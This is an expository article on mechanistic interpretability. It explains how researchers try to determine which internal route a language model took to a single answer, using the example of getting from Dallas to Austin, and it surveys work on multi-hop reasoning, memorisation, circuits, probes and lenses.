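# Identifying which internal mechanism produced a particular output on a particular input

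## What the question asks, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets its billions of numerical parameters, and nobody writes down the steps the trained model takes to get from a question to an answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps from the numbers the model computes along the way. One of its problems is to identify which internal steps produced a particular answer to a particular question.

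A competent language model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes an almost identical prompt. The model could first identify the state, Texas, and then find its capital. Texas would then be the bridge entity, the middle fact that the prompt never states. Or the model could go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", because the two names often occur together in text and the word "capital" further favors "Austin". A high probability on "Austin" is consistent with either mechanism.

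The two mechanisms should behave differently in other cases. Few texts mention the small Texas town of Muleshoe alongside Austin, so the direct association between them should be weak. Finding the state first should still work, as long as the model has stored which state Muleshoe is in. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and the developers updated the model with only that fact, the two-step computation should give Houston for Dallas, while the direct association should still give Austin.

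A route, or mechanism, is the chain of internal steps that takes a model from one input to one output. A shallow route gives the right answer through memorisation or a surface cue, and fails once that cue changes. A general route computes the answer from the facts that determine it, so it also works on new cases of the same kind. A general route need not be human-like. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, as on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

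*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a shallow route can pass for a general one. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Models that saw only single-fact biographies answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The researchers then added two-step sentences about some of the people to the training text. In the best condition, accuracy on two-step questions rose to 76% for people who appeared in those sentences but were left out of the later question-answering practice. It stayed at 1% for people who had never appeared in a two-step sentence. Karmim and colleagues infer that the models had learned associations tied to particular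 people rather than a reusable procedure. Someone who tested the models only on people from the first group might well have concluded that they could compose facts in general.

These models had at most 774 million parameters, and larger ones do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, so that models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Models had to reply at once, without written reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% when a string of filler text followed the question. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) also turned reasoning off, and counted only questions whose component facts the model could answer separately. The large open models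 DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37–64% of the two-step questions right. They got all of them right when the same kind of facts were written into the prompt.

So a model that has stored both facts may not combine them, but models do this often enough that we can't rule it out. We therefore can't tell from a right answer alone which route the model took, and it may have taken more than one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku took the two steps through Texas while a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

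### How a transformer computes the next token

Both ways of reaching "Austin" have to use the same parts of the model. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At each position, it holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers that a model computes at a given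 layer and position are its activations there.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. A head at the word "is" computes a weight for each position up to its own, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Heads can't use later positions, so the position of "Dallas" can draw on "capital" and "state" but not on "is". The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works within one position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. People often think of an MLP as a lookup table in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what goes with each pattern.

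After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

On the Dallas prompt, the direct association needs very little of this. A head at "is" can read from "Dallas" and raise the logit of "Austin". Elhage and colleagues proved that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a table of word pairs (such as "Barack" followed by "Obama") plus a table of patterns in which an earlier word and the present word together make a particular next word more likely. "Dallas … is Austin" could be an entry in the second table. Large models can also store such a pairing in other ways, such as in an MLP.

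The two-step computation has to go through more stages. Something must first write Texas into the stream, perhaps an MLP at the position of "Dallas". A head must then carry it to the end of the prompt, and a later component must turn Texas and "capital" together into Austin. (The order can vary, but Texas has to appear before anything can use it.)

Since every component adds to the stream, the final logits split into a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the unembedding, Ferrando and colleagues write it in this form:

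$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} W_U + \sum_{l} m^{l} W_U$$

Here $x_n$ is the starting vector of the last token, $a^{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds at the last position, $m^l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds there, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The sum gives each component's direct contribution to "Austin" but not the indirect ones, which is a serious gap for the present question. An MLP that writes Texas at the position of "Dallas" has no term in the sum, because it acts at another position, and its whole effect is contained in the terms of later heads and MLPs. A list of direct contributions could therefore look much the same whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

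### Logit difference

Researchers usually measure how far a component favours an answer using the logit difference, which is the score (logit) for one candidate token minus the score for a rival. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a logit of 16, "Houston" 13 and "Sacramento" 11. The difference between Austin and Houston is 3. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, Austin is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as Houston. Against Sacramento, the difference is 5 and the ratio is about 148. If some component added 4 to every logit in the vocabulary, the raw logits would all change, but the differences and probabilities would stay the same.

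The choice of rival token determines what the logit difference measures. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logits of both Austin and Sacramento and nothing to Houston's. It then contributes 2 to the difference between Austin and Houston, but 0 to the difference between Austin and Sacramento. The head promotes state capitals in general and does not help select the right state. Comparing Austin with another state's capital is therefore useful for finding the Texas step, while comparing it with another Texan city is useful for studying how the word "capital" affected the output.

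### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for what they call features, each of which represents one recognisable thing, such as Texas. A feature is either a direction in activation space or a unit of a substitute component that imitates part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concept is still fuzzy.

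A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The result depends on what the researcher counts as a component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the smallest count of units is 234 when the units are attention heads and whole MLPs, and more than 229,000 when they are neurons.

The meaning of "mechanism" has drifted further. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", ranging from research that establishes causes inside the network to any interpretability research. The Dallas question fits the strict sense of "mechanism" in Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, which is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. A circuit alone doesn't meet this definition, because it lists parts, and two different routes can run through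 the same parts. For example, the same MLP can supply Texas on one prompt and a memorised pairing on another.

### A capability, an average and a single case

People who ask how a model answers questions like the Dallas one may want to know what the model can do on the task, which components matter on average over many inputs, or what happened on the Dallas input. People often cite evidence about one of these as if it settled another.

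We measure what a model can do by its accuracy on a test set, but a score such as Gemini 3 Pro's 60% doesn't show how the model got any particular question right.

Which components matter on average is what most work on circuits measures. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, set out the standard calculation, which scores each connection $e$ between components over a set of prompts $D$:

$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} \Big( L\big(M(q \mid do(e \leftarrow e'))\big) - L\big(M(q)\big) \Big)$$

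For every prompt $q$, the researcher runs the model $M$ normally and records a measure $L$, such as the logit difference. The researcher then runs it again, replacing the signal on that one connection with $e'$, the signal from a version of the prompt that lacks the key cue. The score is the average change in $L$, and a connection that matters has a score far from zero. If the model answers 80 of 100 capital-city prompts by way of the state and 20 by direct association, connections that carry the state will get strong scores. But the scores don't show whether the Dallas prompt is among the 80 or the 20, and a famous pair like Dallas and Austin is more likely than most to be among the 20.

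An average over examples hides more when circuits are described in smaller units. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models, keeping the top tenth of units each time. They then measured the share of each example's circuit made up of units that recur in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% for individual neurons. Knocking out a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's, so the coarse circuits are stable partly because they are unspecific. Two routes to "Austin" might well look identical at the level of heads and MLPs. They could differ at the level of neurons, but there the average describes hardly any single example.

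The question concerns a single input, which is harder to measure than a whole task because averaging over many prompts cancels noise. Wu and Barez used the same standard method to find circuits for a simple name-completion task and for individual prompts from it in GPT-2 Small, allowing each circuit 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of the model's performance on it, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than half on average. Running the search on many variants of a prompt and keeping the best result improved recovery, so the search method caused part of the shortfall.

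The extra effort is worthwhile when an important decision depends on a single output. Wu and Barez describe a medical system that decides whether a patient should have surgery, where the clinician needs to know that the decision did not depend on a spurious cue. High accuracy on past patients is some evidence that the system is reliable, but the cue could still mislead it about this patient. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a request either because it represents the request as toxic or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. Either mechanism produces the right response to a toxic request that mentions the group. Someone who knows that the mention of the group caused the refusal can predict that the model will also refuse harmless requests about that group, and can look for those failures before users encounter them.

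### The order of work

The investigator first writes down the rival routes, what each predicts, and inputs on which the predictions differ. The next step is to look for the bridge entity in the activations, using probes (small classifiers that detect a property) or lenses (fixed maps from activations to words). Finding Texas there does not show that the answer depended on it, so the investigator then intervenes, chiefly by patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run. An attribution graph can then trace how the parts affected one another on that prompt, but it usually describes a substitute for the model and has to be checked against the original. It also helps to compare the case with inputs whose route is already trusted. Finally, the investigator reports how often the method gives a wrong verdict and how often it gives none. Lindsey and colleagues report that their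 graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

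## Stating the rival routes and choosing inputs that separate them

Before testing anything, an investigator has to say exactly what each route does. "The model memorised it" is too vague, because it could mean that the model stored the whole sentence, or the pair Dallas and Austin, or the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. (The two-step computation needs that last fact too.) It is better to write each route as a short procedure that a person could carry out by hand. For the Dallas prompt there are at least three:

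- **State first:** find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital.
- **City to capital:** take the city's name and the word "capital", and give the capital that most often appears near them in text.
- **Wording alone:** ignore the city, and give the capital that most often follows a sentence of this form.

All three procedures could produce "Austin", the third only if Austin is the model's default. The next step is to find prompts on which the procedures give different outputs. The predictions below come from working through the procedures by hand, not from running a model, and assume that the default is Austin.

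| Change to the prompt | State first | City to capital | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Oakland instead of Dallas | Sacramento | Sacramento, if texts often pair the two | Austin |
| Muleshoe instead of Dallas | Austin | No clear answer | Austin |
| East St. Louis (in Illinois) instead of Dallas | Springfield | Probably Jefferson City, the capital of Missouri | Austin |
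| "Dallas, Georgia" (a real town) instead of Dallas | Atlanta | Austin, or Atlanta because of the word "Georgia" | Austin |
| State named outright: "The capital of Texas is" | Austin, from the second step alone | No prediction (no city) | No prediction (different wording) |

Swapping in Oakland tests whether the model uses the city at all, but it does little to separate the first two routes, since Oakland and Sacramento probably appear together often. Muleshoe separates them better, though "no clear answer" is hard to score. East St. Louis is the most useful because each route gives a different, definite answer, but it only works if the model has stored that East St. Louis is in Illinois. If the model places it in Missouri, the state-first route also leads to Jefferson City. The investigator should therefore ask for each component fact separately, as the last row does for the second step.

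Naming a state in the prompt can also create a new shortcut. On the Georgia prompt, the model could get "Atlanta" directly from "Georgia", so that answer is weak evidence about which route it used. "Austin" would be much stronger evidence that the association with Dallas dominated.

Another option is to change the order of the information. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that did arithmetic without written steps and treated every operation as if order didn't matter. This worked when problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the premises came in random order.

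### Memorisation and reasoning

The usual names for these routes don't match the procedures exactly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose working definitions in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence from training, and it typically still works only if changes to the wording are small. Comprehension is answering from learned associations between tokens, and it still works under paraphrase. Reasoning is a search through intermediate concepts, in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop.

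On these definitions, the city-to-capital route is comprehension. It would still work if the prompt were reworded as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", so paraphrasing can't separate it from the state-first route. The state-first route isn't quite reasoning either, because it always takes the same two steps. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a transformer can run such a fixed sequence in one pass, but struggles when the number of steps depends on the input.

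Different models can also answer the same question by different routes. For example, a model that has seen three school maths problems of some type may need to work through several steps to solve a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

We would want a model to recall a single fact, such as where the author Astrid Lindgren was born. It can't compute her birthplace, so it must either recall it or guess it from something like the sound of her name.

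### Sorting right answers by how the model reached them

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use the Lindgren example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* to introduce PrISM, a method for collecting prompts that each illustrate one kind of prediction. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, and built a separate dataset for each model because models differ in what they have stored.

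The method checks three things about a prompt and the model's prediction. The first is whether the model is completing a fact, which requires an answer of the right type, such as a place name after "was born in". The second is whether the prediction is confident, meaning it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. The third is whether the prediction could be based on a surface cue.

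Three filters look for such cues. One checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL continued "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". Another asks the model in which city or country the name is common, and flags the prediction if it appears among the top ten answers. The last replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the prediction if the model still ranks it in the top ten. (This is the wording-alone route from the Dallas table.)

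The filters can miss cues, so the researchers also estimated whether the model had stored the fact. For heuristics, they used invented subjects, which the model could not have stored facts about. For exact recall, they used real subjects with popularity scores above 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views. The table gives the four resulting scenarios, with examples from GPT-2 XL. Its last column summarises causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name and then restores one activation at a time to see how much of the answer's probability returns.

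| Scenario | Selection | Example | Where restoring activations mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Shortened Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subject; answer of the right type in the top three for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
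| Heuristics recall | Invented subject; confident answer; one type of surface cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | No single position |
| Exact fact recall | Popular real subject; confident, correct answer; no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Middle-layer MLPs, last token of the subject's name |

A second experiment on GPT-2 XL also separated the scenarios. The researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name. The probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It barely fell for heuristics, and it rose when the cue was the wording of the prompt.

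Saynova and colleagues then pooled 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. Causal tracing on the pooled examples gave roughly the same average results as on exact recall alone, with a peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name. Someone who saw only the pooled average would conclude that the model looks up a stored fact there, although 67% of the examples were not exact recall.

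Earlier research may have mixed mechanisms in this way. Kevin Meng and colleagues based their 2022 account of where GPT-2 XL stores facts on 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly. When Saynova and colleagues checked these prompts, they found that 510 may have relied on heuristics and only about 478 were likely to be exact recall. The peak was clearer in the exact-recall cases alone, so this doesn't refute the earlier account, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a model produced all its correct answers by the same mechanism.

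The most relevant result for judging one output is a small classifier that predicted the scenario from the causal tracing results of a single example. It was right 72–78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. On GPT-2 XL it correctly classified 180 of 250 exact-recall cases and misclassified 52 as heuristics. These scores may overstate how well it distinguishes the scenarios, because the heuristics examples all have invented subjects and the exact-recall examples all have popular ones, so the classifier could partly be detecting whether the name is familiar. The same concern applies, less severely, to the differences between the causal tracing results.

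PrISM is meant to collect clean examples of each scenario, and the researchers don't claim that it can sort every prompt. Its filters show only that a cue was available, not that the model used it. They also miss some cases. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that no filter could explain, such as that "Nina Schopenhauer" worked in philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. In causal tracing, the last token of the prompt mattered more when the researchers used predictions to which the model gave low probability.

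### Blended routes in two-step questions

Two-step questions produce the same kind of blend. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 (3B) tasks such as going from a landmark to its country's capital, or from a film to its director's year of birth. They kept only the questions for which the model got both the component facts and the final answer right. They used a lens to look for the intermediate fact in each layer and scored it by its highest rank in the lens's list of words at any layer, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on.

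The intermediate fact showed up clearly on average across the correct answers, but the results varied by task. Nearly every example showed the English opposite first when the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, while almost none showed the director when it had to give the director's year of birth. Across all examples, 82% scored either at least 0.5 or below 0.1, so the intermediate word was usually either near the top of the list or outside the top ten. A lens can miss an intermediate word that the model did use, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

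How well a single fixed offset carried a task's input vectors to its answer vectors partly predicted whether the task would lack the intermediate fact. The better the offset fitted, the weaker the sign of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across tasks). Accuracy was a much poorer predictor (r² = 0.22), so a high score on a task does not necessarily mean that the model solves it in two steps.

### Building two-step questions without shortcuts

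One response is to choose questions that should have no shortcut. Pan and colleagues report that when researchers removed questions with a direct link between subject and answer, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three. A benchmark that keeps those questions could therefore mostly measure shortcut use.

Detkov and colleagues built their questions by walking at random through Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, along relations such as "director" or "birth year". They discarded a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if one entity's name contained a later one, since the model could then copy the answer. On the remaining questions, accuracy was 37–64% with two steps and at most 12% with four or more. The filter is good but can miss shortcuts, because two entities can often appear together in text without being linked in Wikidata.

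In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions by joining unrelated facts. He tried to choose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and did the same for the intermediate facts. He also required each step to involve some real retrieval. For example, a question about the birthday of "the 17th US president" is closer to one step than two, because that phrase is such a common way of referring to Andrew Johnson.

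Even with those precautions, accuracy depended heavily on which facts the questions used. On a subset about better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. So an accuracy figure for "two-step questions" is a poor guide to a particular question unless that question's facts are about as familiar as those in the test.

The strictest option is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that combined them. No text from the original training could contain the answers, so a right answer is strong evidence that the model combined the facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Failure is harder to interpret, because facts learned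 in fine-tuning may behave differently from those learned in the original training. Testing with invented facts therefore gives few false positives but misses some models that can combine ordinary facts.

### Many narrow rules

The rivals so far have been either shallow or general, but some models fit neither description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied simple arithmetic in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found neither a stored table of sums nor a learned procedure like the one children use, with columns and carrying.

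Their running example is "226 − 68 =", which the model completes with 158. They used patching to find the components that affected the answers, and confirmed that these accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) accounted for most of the layers' effect on the answers. They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others depended on different patterns, such as whether the first number was even. These neurons each add a little to the score for 158, and together they make it the top answer.

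The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into rule types of this sort. To test whether the rules caused the answers, they switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

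The model's mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. The sums it got wrong matched slightly more rules than the sums it got right, but in total those rules boosted the correct answer slightly less.

There are limits to how far this carries. The researchers defined the rule types themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. They also used only models that read a number like 226 as one token, and a model that reads digits separately might well learn something closer to carrying. Still, the result is a problem for a two-way verdict. Each rule is narrow and looks like a memorised shortcut, but each covers many sums, and together they can answer sums that the model has never seen. (Lindsey and colleagues also found several routes running in parallel when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds.)

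### Memorised exceptions on top of a general route

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a different mixture by training small transformers on data with deliberate mistakes. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 examples, and another answered two-step questions about invented people, such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. For instance, the addition data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143, when the true sum is 5485. These mistakes separate the routes, because addition can't produce 7143 and a model that gives that answer must have memorised it.

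By the end of training, the models had memorised nearly all the wrong answers and were still almost perfect on new questions, but they had not learned to do the two separately. Early in training, the addition model gave the true sum for the corrupted examples, although it had seen only wrong answers for them. It later switched to the memorised answers but still computed the true ones. At layer 2, a lens recovered the first digit of the true sum in about 50% of the corrupted examples and the first digit of the memorised answer in about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

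In the question-answering model, the researchers removed the bridge entity (Adam's mentor) from the activations. This made memorised answers substantially less likely, even though the model could have gone straight from the question to the stored name without using the mentor. The effect on ordinary two-step answers was larger.

The addition model shows how this can work at the level of neurons. Before the model memorised wrong answers, one of its neurons was active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. After the model had memorised that example, the neuron's activation on it had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped produce the wrong answer, but its general pattern of activation stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic. When they put the earlier activations back into the final model, it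 lost much of its ability to reproduce the memorised answers but did almost as well as before on ordinary sums.

These were tiny models, with four and eight layers, and large language models may memorise in other ways. But if they do something similar, finding that removing Texas makes "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt would not show, as is often inferred, that the model worked the answer out. A memorised answer built on top of the two-step computation would also become less likely.

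### Verdicts that are mixtures or degrees

The investigator should therefore allow for verdicts other than "shallow" and "general". Several routes can contribute to the same output in different amounts. For example, "Austin" might depend mostly on Texas, with some direct support from "Dallas". Routes also differ in how many other cases they would cover. A stored pair covers one city, a rule about results between 150 and 180 covers thousands of subtractions, and proper column subtraction covers them all. How much a model relied on a route is a separate question from how general that route is, since a model might rely entirely on one that is only moderately general.

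It helps to decide beforehand which results would indicate a mixture of routes, because otherwise almost any pattern can pass for "a bit of both". For the Dallas prompt, if the model combines the state-first route with a direct association from city to capital, it should usually be right about Muleshoe but less confident than about Dallas, and its errors on East St. Louis should lean towards Jefferson City. If those errors are instead scattered over unrelated capitals, the direct association explains them poorly.

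### What variants cannot settle

If a model gets every variant in the Dallas table right, that is good evidence that it can find the state and then the capital, but much weaker evidence that it did so for Dallas. The model may use one route where it has a strong association and another where it has none. For example, it may have memorised the answer for Dallas but work out the answer for Muleshoe. Du and colleagues suggest something like this to explain why small changes to a prompt so easily disrupt memorised answers. On their account, the general result is still present in the model and becomes the output when the memorised one fails. In that case, changing the city to test for memorisation would make the model switch to the general route, and its correct answer would hide the fact that it had memorised the answer for Dallas.

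Small changes to the input seem to change the route. When Khandelwal and Pavlick had the model add a number and then double the result, whether an intermediate value was visible depended on whether the number was 10 or 100. They usually gave the model only example inputs and answers, because spelling out the two relations might push it towards taking two steps. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" spells out both relations, so a variant that says more or less about the state may change the route as well as the difficulty.

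Wrong answers on the variants are ambiguous too. The model may not have stored where Muleshoe is, which is easy to check, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, Llama 3 (3B) failed on 20–100% of the questions for which it had all the component facts, depending on the task. A model that fails on Muleshoe for this reason could still have used Texas as an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, where both facts are more familiar.

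All three routes give the same output on the original prompt, so further prompting can't directly show which one the model took. But only the state-first route requires Texas to appear in the intermediate activations.

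## Reading intermediate results from activations

If the model answered the Dallas prompt by first identifying the state, an investigator with the right tool should be able to read Texas in its activations before the answer forms. The investigator checks each layer for Texas, at the position of "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt, and notes where Texas and Austin first appear.

A probe tests for one property that the investigator chose in advance, whereas a lens gives a ranked list of words, which may include some that nobody thought to look for.

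### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer and position, $w$ is the vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. A total of 0 gives a $p$ of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives a $p$ of about 0.95.

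To train a Texas probe, the investigator runs the model on many prompts about cities, records $h$ for each prompt, and labels each $h$ 1 if the city is in Texas and 0 if not. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average error over the prompts, where the error is $-\log p$ for a Texas prompt and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

The activation at "Dallas" almost certainly identifies the name. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore learn from its training labels that this name goes with Texas, even if the model never computed that link. Testing the probe on cities that were not in its training data helps rule this out.

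John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check, the control task, in 2019. For the Texas probe, the investigator would label each city by tossing a coin, keep that label wherever the city appears, and train an identical probe to predict it in new sentences about the same cities. The model can't have stored the coin tosses, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe's memorising. If the Texas probe classifies 95% of new sentences correctly and the coin-toss probe scores 90%, the Texas result means little, but if the coin-toss probe scores only 55%, the Texas probe is probably picking up something that the model represents.

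If all the prompts ask for capitals, a probe meant to detect "Texas" could be detecting "Austin" instead. Researchers at Anthropic reduced this risk in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). For each intermediate fact, they collected prompts that hint at it in different ways and ask different questions about it. To get a direction for the fact, they averaged the activations over those prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate facts.

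### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final rescaling step, multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and ranks the resulting scores:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The top word is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

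*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the top words are fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. A two-step route would produce this order.

The method relies on middle layers storing information in the same form as the last layer, which is less true of earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a question whose unstated intermediate step was Mars and whose answer was red. In layers before 58% of the model's depth, it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

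An alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction, which makes it poorly suited to finding intermediate steps. On the Mars question, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked it above Mars. Someone relying on it could easily conclude that the model never used Mars as an intermediate step.

### Patchscopes

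Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. It uses the model itself to put an activation into words. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used it in this way:

1. Run the model on the question and copy the activation at one layer and position.
2. Prepare a second prompt that pairs names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x".
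3. Run the model on this second prompt, but replace the activation at "x" with the copied one.
4. Let the model continue the text, and check whether it mentions the bridge entity.

The method needs no training and can give whole phrases. But Liu and colleagues warn that activations from shallow layers can produce random text, which often names common countries and cities and so may match the bridge by chance. Questions like the Dallas one also have a problem of their own, because the model can draw on anything it learned in training when it writes the description. An activation that represented only Dallas could lead it to write "Dallas is a city in Texas", and the investigator could mistake Texas for a step in the first run when it came from the second.

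### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It averages over many unrelated contexts to estimate which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry gives how much one number in the final residual stream would change if one number in an earlier activation changed very slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

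$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the earlier activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The readout is the same as for the logit lens, with $J_\ell$ inserted:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

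The averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different contexts. In a question about legs, strengthening the "spider" concept may mainly make "eight" more likely, while in a story it may favour "web". Averaging over many passages should cancel most of these effects and leave the one that recurs, a higher probability of outputting "spider".

On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens found "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22–24, several layers before the logit lens found it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the J-lens found the concepts most reliably on all six. It was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions, so the logit lens, which is simpler, may often be enough for a case like the Dallas example.

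The lens has one vector per token in the vocabulary, the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more of these vectors than there are dimensions in the residual stream, so sums of them could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The tokens in this component were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mostly the upcoming word in the last few. Between about layers 38 and 92, they often named concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

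### Swapping one concept for another

Finding "spider" in a list doesn't show that the model used it. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused concept to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether the model uses such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two of them inside the model, which is a narrow form of patching.

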